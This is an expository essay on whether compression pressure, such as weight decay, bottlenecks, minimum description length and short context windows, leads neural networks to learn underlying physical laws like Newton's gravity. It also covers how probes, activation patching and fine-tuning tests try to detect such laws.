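# Compression pressure and whether it makes neural networks learn underlying laws

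## What compression pressure is and why it might favour laws

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later found a law of force that produces those ellipses. The sun pulls on a planet with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, and this pull shapes the orbit from moment to moment. An astronomer can use either account to predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's explains the orbits. Kepler's laws can be derived from Newton's, which also apply to many problems that Kepler's geometry can't help with. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this history in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to ask what a neural network has learned when it predicts well.

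The generative law of a dataset is the rule that produced the data. For orbits, that is Newton's force law. A surface regularity is a pattern that holds in the data but is not the rule that produced them. The ellipse is an unusually good one because it is exact for a lone planet circling a sun, but it becomes inaccurate once a second heavy body also pulls on the planet. A network has a mechanistic representation of the law when it computes its output using internal variables that correspond to the law's quantities (here, the force on the planet). A network can predict well without such a representation. Vafa and colleagues trained one that forecast orbits accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for having the law.

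Compression pressure is any training constraint that makes a model do its task with less information in its inputs, activations or weights. Researchers hope that a network constrained in this way will drop the many particular patterns in its data and keep the one rule behind them.

### How a network is trained

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that chain that are adjusted during training and stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input.

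The transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (word fragments, numbers or other symbols). It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, mixes information between positions through an operation called attention, and outputs a probability for each possible answer or next token. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) use a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 97, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Their transformer turns each of its two input tokens into 512 numbers, applies a single layer and produces 97 scores, one per possible answer.

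Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and an optimiser nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Most training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes weight decay as standard in language-model training. Weight decay began as an explicit penalty on the squares of the weights, though *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) finds that its role in current practice is much more complicated.

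Off-distribution inputs are inputs of a kind that did not occur in training, so an input can be new without being off-distribution. Manir and Rupa train on 1,882 of the possible pairs of numbers and test on the other 7,527. The test pairs are new, but they are not off-distribution because they come from the same random draw. If the training set had contained only pairs that sum to less than 97, every pair that wraps around would be off-distribution. A network that had learned plain addition would then score perfectly in training and fail on all of those pairs.

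### Inputs, activations and weights

A short context length caps how many past observations or tokens the model can use for its next prediction. Newton's law needs very few because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the next position over a small time step depends only on the present position and the one before it. A curve-fitter works from a long stretch of orbit, so shortening the context deprives it of the data it needs. A short context doesn't limit the weights, though, so a network that receives two positions at a time could still store a very large table of what comes next.

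A bottleneck, a layer or channel that can carry only limited information, puts compression pressure on activations. This compression is usually measured by the mutual information between the input and the internal representation, which is roughly the number of bits the activations reveal about the input. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a known failure of this measure: an encoder (the part of a network that maps inputs to representations) can memorise its training answers and still look compressed. In modular addition, for example, a layer that carries only the answer carries 6.6 bits, whether the earlier layers worked out the sum or looked it up. The memorised list is stored in the weights, so a measure of activations does not detect it.

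The fix is to add a term for how much the encoder depends on the training data. Yang and colleagues prove that this term is at most the expected length of a code for the weights. A short description of the weights therefore limits this term, but narrow activations alone do not.

Constraints on the weights can also conflict with one another. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) use a simple model in which a single weight can hold $\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits, where $\lambda$ is its largest allowed size and $\delta$ is the finest step that makes a difference. Weight decay lowers $\lambda$, while rounding the weights, or adding noise to them during training, raises $\delta$. A weight that ranges up to 8 in steps of 1/8 holds 6 bits, as does one that ranges up to 1 in steps of 1/64, so a network can shrink its weights and still store as much information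 by using finer steps. DeMoss and colleagues report that this happens in their experiments. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out that 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes far more bits to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 against 1/10). The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is therefore a poor proxy for description length.

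### Counting the bits

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting discrete answers, is already a count of bits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the correct answers to a receiver who has the same inputs and the same model. An efficient code gives likely answers short codewords, and the ideal length for an answer with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer that the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit, one at 1/97 takes 6.6 bits, and one at 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that this length is the cross-entropy loss. For text, the losses on successive tokens add up to the code length of the whole passage, and arithmetic coding gets within two bits of that total, by the bound in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026). *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language-model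 training already optimizes for maximum compression.

That covers only part of the message, because the receiver needs the model too. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concedes that, strictly speaking, the bits for the parameters belong in the count. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts them there. In the notation of *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

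$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $L(D \mid H)$ the number that describe the data with the model's help. An extra bit of model is worth having if it saves more than one bit of data. Minimising cross-entropy alone lowers the second term and leaves the first one free to grow.

$L(H)$ is hard to measure for a real network. Writing out every weight in full greatly overstates it, because much of what the weights contain is noise left over from the random start and from training. The prequential code avoids this by giving the receiver the trained network without sending any weights. Sender and receiver begin with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a first batch of answers with its network, and both train on that batch. The sender then encodes the next batch with the improved network, and they repeat this until all the answers have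 been sent. Yang and colleagues take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number the trained network would have needed to encode the same answers. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that this difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

The ideal code for an object is the shortest program that outputs it and then halts, and the length of that program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of $N$ ones has a complexity of about $\log N$, because a program only needs to specify how many ones to print. A random string of $N$ bits has a complexity of about $N$, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov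 Complexity and Deep Learning*).

No algorithm computes this quantity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Upper bounds are easy to find, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original, so the shortest program can be no longer than the two combined. Lower bounds are very hard to prove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem of Gregory Chaitin that any formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that the complexity of any particular string exceeds it, even though the complexity of nearly all long strings does. Researchers can therefore show that a network is simple by compressing it, but a network that compresses badly may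 still have a short description that nobody has found.

### A table against a rule

Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 input pairs. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes $\log_2 97 \approx 6.6$ bits, so a full table of answers takes about 62,100 bits. Using this table as the model reduces $L(D \mid H)$ to zero but raises $L(H)$ by the same amount, so the total description length doesn't change. DeMoss and colleagues use this case to show that memorising is not compressing.

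Suppose that describing the rule takes 1,000 bits. This figure is illustrative and generous, since the rule can be written in eight characters, "(a+b)%97", in a common programming language. Each example adds 6.6 bits to the table, but the description of the rule stays the same length.

| Examples | Table (bits) | Rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 660 | 1,000 |
| 152 | 1,003 | 1,000 |
| 1,882 | 12,400 | 1,000 |
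| 9,409 | 62,100 | 1,000 |

The rule is a shorter description than a table of the training answers once there are at least 152 examples. For Manir and Rupa's training set, it is one-twelfth as long as the table. The rule also gives the answers to the 7,527 pairs outside that set, and adding those answers to the table would take another 49,700 bits.

### The argument for laws and its three assumptions

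The same arithmetic applies to rivals cleverer than a table. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total cost of a model as a fixed price for its description plus a price per example for whatever it fails to predict. Take a surface regularity that costs 200 bits to state and narrows each answer down to two equally likely candidates, which leaves one bit to pay per example. A 1,000-bit law that leaves nothing to pay overtakes it after 800 examples. In general the law wins once

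$$N > \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the law}}{\text{bits per example that the law saves}}.$$

A learner that minimises total description length should therefore arrive at the law, given enough data. This argument, the simplest for compression pressure, assumes that the data are varied enough for the law to save more bits than are needed to state it, that the code can express the law briefly, and that training finds the short solution.

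The variety of the training data affects how much the law saves per example. If some other regularity predicts the data as well as the law does, the law saves nothing over it, however much data there is. For example, 4,753 of the 9,409 pairs sum to less than 97. A network trained on all of those would have about thirty times the data that the rule needs to beat a table, but plain addition would still be the shorter description because it omits the step of taking the remainder. The same problem arises with orbits of single planets. Newton's and Kepler's theories both need four numbers to fix an orbit in a plane. Newton's uses position and velocity, while Kepler's uses the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's place on it. The data therefore take equally long to describe under either theory, and the total descriptions differ only in how long the theory itself takes to state.

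Learning theory does not close this gap. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends trading some fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. He argues that training error is a reliable guide to error on new data only if the set of hypotheses is suitably restricted. But this guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, and he notes that a shift in distribution threatens it. The guarantee supports the belief that short models do well on more data from the same distribution, which the plain-addition network would also do. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the mechanism is a prerequisite for radical generalisation outside that distribution.

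Whether a law is short depends on the code. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* repeats an old philosophical objection that a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language used to express it. Kolmogorov's theory limits the difference between universal languages to a constant, which is negligible when the data run to millions of bits but can matter when two theories differ by a few hundred. The embeddings in Manir and Rupa's transformer are 97 × 512 = 49,664 numbers. At 32 bits each, they alone take about 1.6 million bits, some 25 times the full table of answers, so memorising the table takes far fewer bits under that code. Shaw and colleagues accordingly treat the choice of code for the weights as the choice of what the objective favours, and they prove that transformers admit codes that approach the ideal of program length as the models grow.

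A law can also be simple to write down but require too much computation to apply. In Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule updates a grid of cells, and predicting the grid many steps ahead means applying the rule many times. An observer without the computing power for that can predict better by learning the recurring shapes, their speeds and what happens when they collide, although these take longer to describe than the rule. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on a one-dimensional relative of the game. A transformer that had to predict the final state directly learned more of this structure as its training compute grew. A version that wrote out the intermediate states did worse at first, but past a threshold of compute its description suddenly became much shorter, probably because it had learned the rule itself. A network with a fixed number of layers and no room for intermediate steps may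 well achieve its best compression by learning the patterns.

Even if an objective favours the law, training may not find it. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a low-complexity transformer that solves an algorithmic task. Their description-length objective favoured it, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution. When networks do find a rule, it is also unclear whether limited capacity is the reason. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight and memorise until that capacity is full, then begin to generalise, as one would expect from the compression argument. But Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that some small transformers trained on modular arithmetic generalised straight away despite having ample capacity to memorise the training set, because at that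 size generalising was faster than memorising. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later, a pattern called grokking that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described in *Grokking*. A constrained network may therefore learn the law because the law is quick to learn, so its success is not by itself evidence that compression was the cause.

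## How to test whether a model has learned a law

A planet circles a fixed centre at distance 1, with position $q(t) = (\cos t, \sin t)$ at time $t$. Differentiating twice shows that its acceleration is $-q$. An inverse-square attraction with $GM = 1$ (the gravitational constant times the central mass) produces an acceleration of $-q/|q|^3$, and a spring with constant 1 per unit of mass produces $-q$. Since $|q| = 1$ throughout the orbit, the two expressions are equal, and both laws fit any recording of this orbit perfectly.

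As with Kepler's and Newton's theories, compression can only favour the law that is shorter to state, which here is the spring's $-q$. An ideal compressor given only this orbit would select the spring law even if the real force were gravity.

### More data or different data

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, use this pair of laws to work out which further observations would help. They release the planet from rest at distance 2. Its initial inward acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring, so after 0.4 units of time it is at distance 1.98 under gravity and 1.84 under the spring. If the instrument's readings have a standard error of 0.1, an observer who sees one release picks the wrong law 24.5% of the time, and one who sees sixteen does so 0.3% of the time. An observer who only rewatches the circular orbit is wrong half the time, however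 often they watch it. Taking the reading later reduces the number of releases needed to get the error rate down to 1%, from 179 at time 0.2 to three at time 0.6.

Their general result covers any suitably bounded class of candidate laws. With a large enough budget, some learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if each pair of different laws predicts different average outcomes for at least one experiment that the apparatus allows. If two laws predict the same average outcome for every allowed experiment, a larger network or a better optimiser can't tell them apart, because the data doesn't contain the missing information.

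Sometimes new experiments don't help either. In Yuan and Liu's example, an unknown strength $g$ scales an input's effect on a system, and a sensor multiplies the system's state by an unknown factor $c$. Doubling $g$ and halving $c$ leaves every reading unchanged, whatever the input. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to point the sensor at a state whose value is already known. Even when experiments do separate the laws, halving the typical error for an arbitrary one-dimensional law that doesn't change too abruptly takes about 32 times the experimental budget in the worst case.

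These theorems assume that the true law is among the candidates and that the noise is known. They establish what can be learned from a dataset, but a particular network may have learned something else from it, so finding out what it learned requires testing the network itself.

### Reading quantities from activations

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations $h$ on many inputs, and fits a linear formula $\hat{s} = Wh + b$ to the true values $s$ of, say, the force on a planet. The usual score on held-out inputs is

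$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A probe's high score means little without a comparison, because the quantity may already be readable from the network's input. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three video generators on simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying balls. Their probes predicted the strength of gravity from the activations for a single time slice with an $R^2$ between 0.41 and 0.81. Probes on the compressed video for the same slice reached only 0.07 to 0.12, so the networks had gathered information from other time slices.

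But gravity, speed and momentum describe the state of a scene, while a law determines how one state leads to the next. Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes don't test whether the law holds. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show that probes can miss errors in a model's dynamics, using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. They took a perfect model of the cart and added noise to its predictions of the next state. Probes still read the current state with an $R^2$ of 1, while a controller that planned with the predictions did worse and worse. They propose encoding the present state, using the model to predict forward, and comparing the prediction with an encoding of what actually happens. If the model has the right dynamics, the two match.

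### Changing the activations

A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. One way to test this is activation patching, in which an experimenter copies some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies this method to an image network that counts objects. In the network's last layers, probes read the total count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those activations from a two-object image into a one-object image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but the same copying changed the answer from one to two.

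Other kinds of networks also show this split between what can be read from them and what affects their output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports that a language model's representation of its user's expertise was most readable at layer 8. Changing it there had no effect, but the same change past the network's midpoint did. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the directions linear probes found in a network that solves Sudoku and mazes had no special causal importance when the experimenters removed them.

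A quantity can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, partly because quantities in physics are functions of one another. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers to predict the motion of a mass on a spring and considered three numerical methods the networks might be using. Each method has its own intermediate quantity, and all three quantities could be read from the activations, with best $R^2$ values of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. The researchers then replaced activations with values rebuilt from each quantity. This worked best, by an order of magnitude, for the third method, which multiplies the current position and velocity by an exact matrix. They suspect that the networks used only this method. When they made artificial activations from the matrix alone, the other two quantities were about as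 readable as in the real networks.

A successful intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe score, but a failed one is hard to interpret. In a simpler task, predicting $y = wx$ from examples, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set the internal value of $w$ to 0.5 in 25 networks. This worked fully in four, partly in five and not at all in sixteen. The sixteen may not have used $w$, or the experimenters may have changed the wrong part of the activations. In a successful intervention, Kneifl and colleagues pushed video generators' activations along a probe's direction, and balls that would have rolled left rolled right. The generators therefore use a representation of which way a ball rolls, but this doesn't show whether the balls accelerate correctly.

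### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues base a test on the fact that Newton's laws apply to more than one kind of problem. If a network has learned a law, a little training on a new task that depends on the law should lead it to extrapolate in line with the law. Their inductive bias probe repeatedly fine-tunes the network (trains it further on a small new dataset) and examines the resulting predictions. Although it is called a probe, it does not read the network's activations.

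The tester first specifies which state $\phi(x)$ belongs to each input $x$. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The tester then makes many small datasets $D$ whose outputs depend only on the state, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each, which gives a predictor $\hat{m}_D$. For two inputs, the extrapolative predictability is

$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x_i)),\, \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\big],$$

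where $\ell$ is a loss and $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of allowed conversions from one prediction to the other. In the orbit experiment the only conversion is to leave the prediction as it is, and the loss is the squared error. $\hat{I}$ is then minus the average squared difference between the two predictions, so it is close to zero when the fine-tuned copies treat the two inputs alike.

An oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state, goes through the same procedure and yields $I^*(x_i, x_j)$. The inductive bias towards the law is the network's average over pairs that the oracle treats as about equally similar:

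$$\mathrm{IB}(\underline{s}, \overline{s}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{I}(X_i, X_j) \,\big|\, \underline{s} \le I^*(X_i, X_j) \le \overline{s}\big].$$

If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, plotting this average against the oracle's value gives a 45-degree line.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues generated 10 million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of one to ten planets and their star at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next coordinate. On new solar systems, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

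They then fine-tuned it on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduced its predictions. Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, and three of the five didn't include distance. The same search found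 the correct law on all five samples when applied to an oracle that received the true state and the same force data, so the data were sufficient. The network did no better in a variant with two bodies of similar mass, where the search gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, with $r$ the distance between them.

The training data help explain why such a good forecaster did so badly here. The simulated planets don't pull on one another, and Vafa and colleagues computed their positions by solving Kepler's equation, so Kepler's geometry fits every training sequence exactly. The model therefore didn't need to compute a force to predict the positions. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to training that lacked certain constraints, including a limit on context length.

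A test with the board game Othello had a similar result. A transformer trained on 20 million games proposed a legal move 99.9% of the time. But after fine-tuning on new tasks, it was worse at telling two different boards apart if they allowed the same legal moves. The list of legal moves is a surface regularity that was enough for the original task.

### When the test changes the network

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a bad result could mean either that the network never learned the law or that the test destroyed it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of extracting the force from it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution.

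| Method | Mean error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 81.5% | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than a linear formula applied to the raw positions. It changed the weights of the deeper layers by about 10%, and the activations there no longer resembled the originals. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

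They also found the opposite error. Their networks for simulating supernovae predicted the next state badly, and a linear probe for internal energy was off by 140% on average. After full fine-tuning, the error was 18%. A tester who saw only the 18% figure would conclude that the network had already learned the physics of supernovae, when it had learned to predict internal energy during fine-tuning.

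This is good evidence that fine-tuning can mislead in both directions, but weaker evidence that the orbit network had learned Newton's law. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which inflates the 0.91. The solar-system experiment used a single star mass, but the 9,000 systems behind Vafa and colleagues' strange formulas had stars of many masses, so a lack of variety in star mass can't explain those formulas. The best formula from the frozen probe was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term, which is only roughly an inverse-square law and lacks the product of the masses.

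Like any probe, the frozen probe also can't show by itself that the network uses the force it read, and nobody intervened on that force to check. A planet on Kepler's ellipse moves faster when it is closer to the sun, so a network that forecasts by geometry also needs the distance, and the force depends on the distance. A probe could therefore read the force from a network that forecasts by geometry or from one that uses the force law.

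### Changing the conditions

The remaining test is to compare the network's forecast with what happens in a situation where the law and alternative rules predict different outcomes, such as an orbit around a star of unfamiliar mass. This test doesn't require access to the activations or changing the weights.

For systems that respond to actions, the cleanest version uses pairs of runs. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) describes such a test for a simulated robot arm. Both runs share the same history, and then one of them receives an extra torque of 10 to 40 newton-metres at one joint for 300 milliseconds. The simulator gives the true change in the joints' acceleration over the first 20 milliseconds, $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$, and the model gives its own prediction, $\Delta_{\text{pred}}$. The score is

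$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta_{\text{pred}}, \Delta_{\text{sim}} \rangle}{\|\Delta_{\text{sim}}\|^2}.$$

A model that predicts the usual motion regardless of the torque scores 0, no matter how accurate its ordinary forecasts are. A score of 1 means the predicted response has the right size along the true direction, but it may still have errors in other directions.

A model can fail under changed conditions even if it has learned the law. Vafa and colleagues' transformer has no tokens for positions more than 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun along either axis, so it couldn't place a planet there even if it had the right force. Success under changed conditions is evidence only against rival laws that predict something different under those conditions. Yuan and Liu give an example of a change that looks informative but doesn't separate the rivals. If the planet starts from rest at a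 distance of about 1.03 and the observer takes a single reading at time 0.6, gravity and the spring put it at exactly the same distance from the centre.

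## Shortening the context: from orbit fitting to forces

Vafa and colleagues gave their orbit network a long record of past positions, and it forecast well without learning Newton's force law. Liu and colleagues tried to get a transformer to learn the force by changing how it receives positions, training it to tolerate errors in its input, and varying the number of past positions in its context. When the context held only two positions, a probe could read the force from the transformer's activations almost perfectly.

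Most of their experiments use a simpler dataset than Vafa and colleagues'. A single planet moves in a plane around a sun fixed at the origin, and $GM = 1$ throughout. The semi-major axis, which is half the length of the ellipse, lies between 0.5 and 2. The eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long thin ellipse, lies between 0 and 0.8. A numerical solver applies Newton's law and records 100 positions at intervals of 0.2. Each record covers about 20 time units and the slowest planet takes about 17.8 to complete an orbit, so a network given the whole record receives at least one complete orbit.

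### Coordinates as tokens

In Vafa and colleagues' network, each of the 7,000 coordinate tokens stands for a bin about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun). The embeddings start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues checked how well it had learned this by fitting a linear probe to the embeddings in the released network. The probe recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly from −50 to 50, that means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant.

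They say this prevents the network from learning gravity, because the force depends on distance and the network can't compute distances without a good map. That conclusion is too strong. The probe was linear and tested only the embeddings, and a network that forecasts so well must represent positions accurately in some form. But random embeddings do make the map harder to learn.

To see what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on sine waves in one dimension, varying the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$. The quality of the map followed

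$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, \frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening the embeddings stopped helping at about eight numbers per token. Using fewer bins puts a compression pressure on the inputs, since a choice among 7,000 bins can carry 12.8 bits and a choice among 128 can carry only 7. At the scale of Vafa and colleagues' vocabulary and embeddings, cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But fewer bins means wider bins, which make the forecasts coarser, so an intermediate number of bins worked best for forecasting orbits, and that number rose with the amount of data.

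The alternative, known as regression, is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that it doesn't have to learn a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced regression's weaker performance to accumulating errors. Their networks saw 50 positions and had to generate the next 50, feeding each prediction back as input. Small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Tokens partly prevent this because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of values.

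To remedy this, they added random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the target exact, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong positions. A standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, and with the noise tuned, regression predicted better than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, tokens could do better when data were plentiful, which fits what Vafa and colleagues saw. But the regression networks still didn't learn Newton's law, even though their forecasts improved. With a long context, they appeared to fit ellipses.

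### Why two positions are enough

Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration from its position. Predicting where the planet goes next also takes its velocity, which is why Yuan and Liu define the physical state as position and velocity together. A second position can stand in for the velocity. For a short time step $\Delta t$, with velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$ at time $t$,

$$r(t + \Delta t) \approx r(t) + \Delta t\, v + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 a,$$

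$$r(t - \Delta t) \approx r(t) - \Delta t\, v + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 a.$$

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity. Substituting Newton's law for $a$ then gives

$$r(t + \Delta t) \approx 2\,r(t) - r(t - \Delta t) - \Delta t^2\, GM\, \frac{r(t)}{|r(t)|^3}.$$

The first two terms on the right give the position the planet would reach if it continued in a straight line at its present speed, and the third shifts that position towards the sun.

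Suppose a planet moves on the unit circle, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. Its previous position is (0.9801, −0.1987) and its current one is (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line at the same speed would put it at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity reduces the first coordinate by 0.04, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

The error in a single step grows roughly with the fourth power of $\Delta t$ and also depends on how sharply the path bends. On the smallest and most eccentric orbit in Liu and colleagues' range, the planet passes within 0.1 of the sun, where its acceleration is 100 times that on the unit circle. From there the formula puts the next position at −3.51 along the long axis, but the true value is about −0.29. A network can't forecast these close passes with this formula alone, so if it forecasts them well from two positions, it has learned something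 more accurate.

Continuing an ellipse takes different information. Every ellipse with a focus at the sun satisfies

$$|r| + e_x x + e_y y = p,$$

where $(e_x, e_y)$ points towards the planet's closest approach and has a length equal to the eccentricity, and $p$ sets the size. There are three unknowns and each position supplies one equation, so the geometry needs three positions. For example, the ellipse with $p = 0.75$ and $(e_x, e_y) = (0.5, 0)$ passes through (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.75), but so does the one with $p = 0.6$ and $(0.2, -0.2)$. On the far side of the sun, the first crosses the horizontal axis at −1.5 and the second at −0.75, so a position there would tell them apart.

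### The sweep over context length

Liu and colleagues trained regression transformers with context lengths from 2 to 100 and fitted linear probes throughout each network. They looked for the size of the force and its two components. They also looked for the parameters of the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the point of closest approach and is proportional to $(e_x, e_y)$. For each quantity, they report the best score from any layer.

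| Context length | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these extremes, the force became steadily harder to read as the context grew, while the ellipse became easier to read. One caption in the appendix reverses this trend, but the rest of the paper supports it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-context network computes forces, as Newton did, and that the long-context network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues it, as Kepler might have.

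Even fairly high scores, like the 0.9s here, can mean little. In these data $GM$ never changes, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive. Both also receive enough information to determine the ellipse. Two positions in a plane supply four numbers, which are enough to fix the orbit if $GM$, the time between the readings and the direction of travel are known. The Timing distinguishes the two ellipses in the example above, because a planet takes 0.61 time units to get from the first position to the second along one and 0.76 along the other. A linear probe may therefore approximate the ellipse's parameters from a network that never computes them.

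The increase from 0.9 to 0.999 is the more informative part, since it cuts the unexplained variance from about 10% to 0.1%. Access to the relevant information can't explain this increase, because the long-context network also receives the current position.

There is a less interesting way to get a good force reading, however. Rearranging the two-position formula gives

$$a(t) \approx \frac{r(t + \Delta t) - 2\,r(t) + r(t - \Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}.$$

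If a network predicts the next position well and still has both inputs in its activations, a weighted sum of those activations therefore gives the approximate components of the force, however the network makes the prediction. This doesn't fully explain the probe's results, because the probe also recovered the size of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. The approximation is also poor close to the sun, where the force is largest. The short-context network therefore probably does compute something close to the force.

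The linear probe doesn't show whether the model uses the force to make its forecast. Liu and colleagues didn't change the force in the activations to see whether the forecast changed with it, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done with the spring. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe finds only implicit knowledge of the force and that the experimenter has to know what to look for. An untrained network with the same two inputs would be a useful comparison, because a linear probe can recover many functions of a few numbers from a wide layer of random calculations.

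Liu and colleagues also didn't test their speculation about generalising far outside the training data. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns would make a fair test, because it obeys the same force law but its path isn't an ellipse. Changing the sun's mass would not be a fair test of the short-context network, because it was trained only on $GM = 1$ and two positions aren't enough to show that the mass is different.

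### What the experimenter already knew

In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues write that such constraints "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". But a context of two positions still builds in rather specific knowledge, because it matches a second-order differential equation, in which position and velocity determine the acceleration. For a cup of coffee cooling in a room of known temperature, one temperature reading would be enough, because the current temperature determines the rate of cooling.

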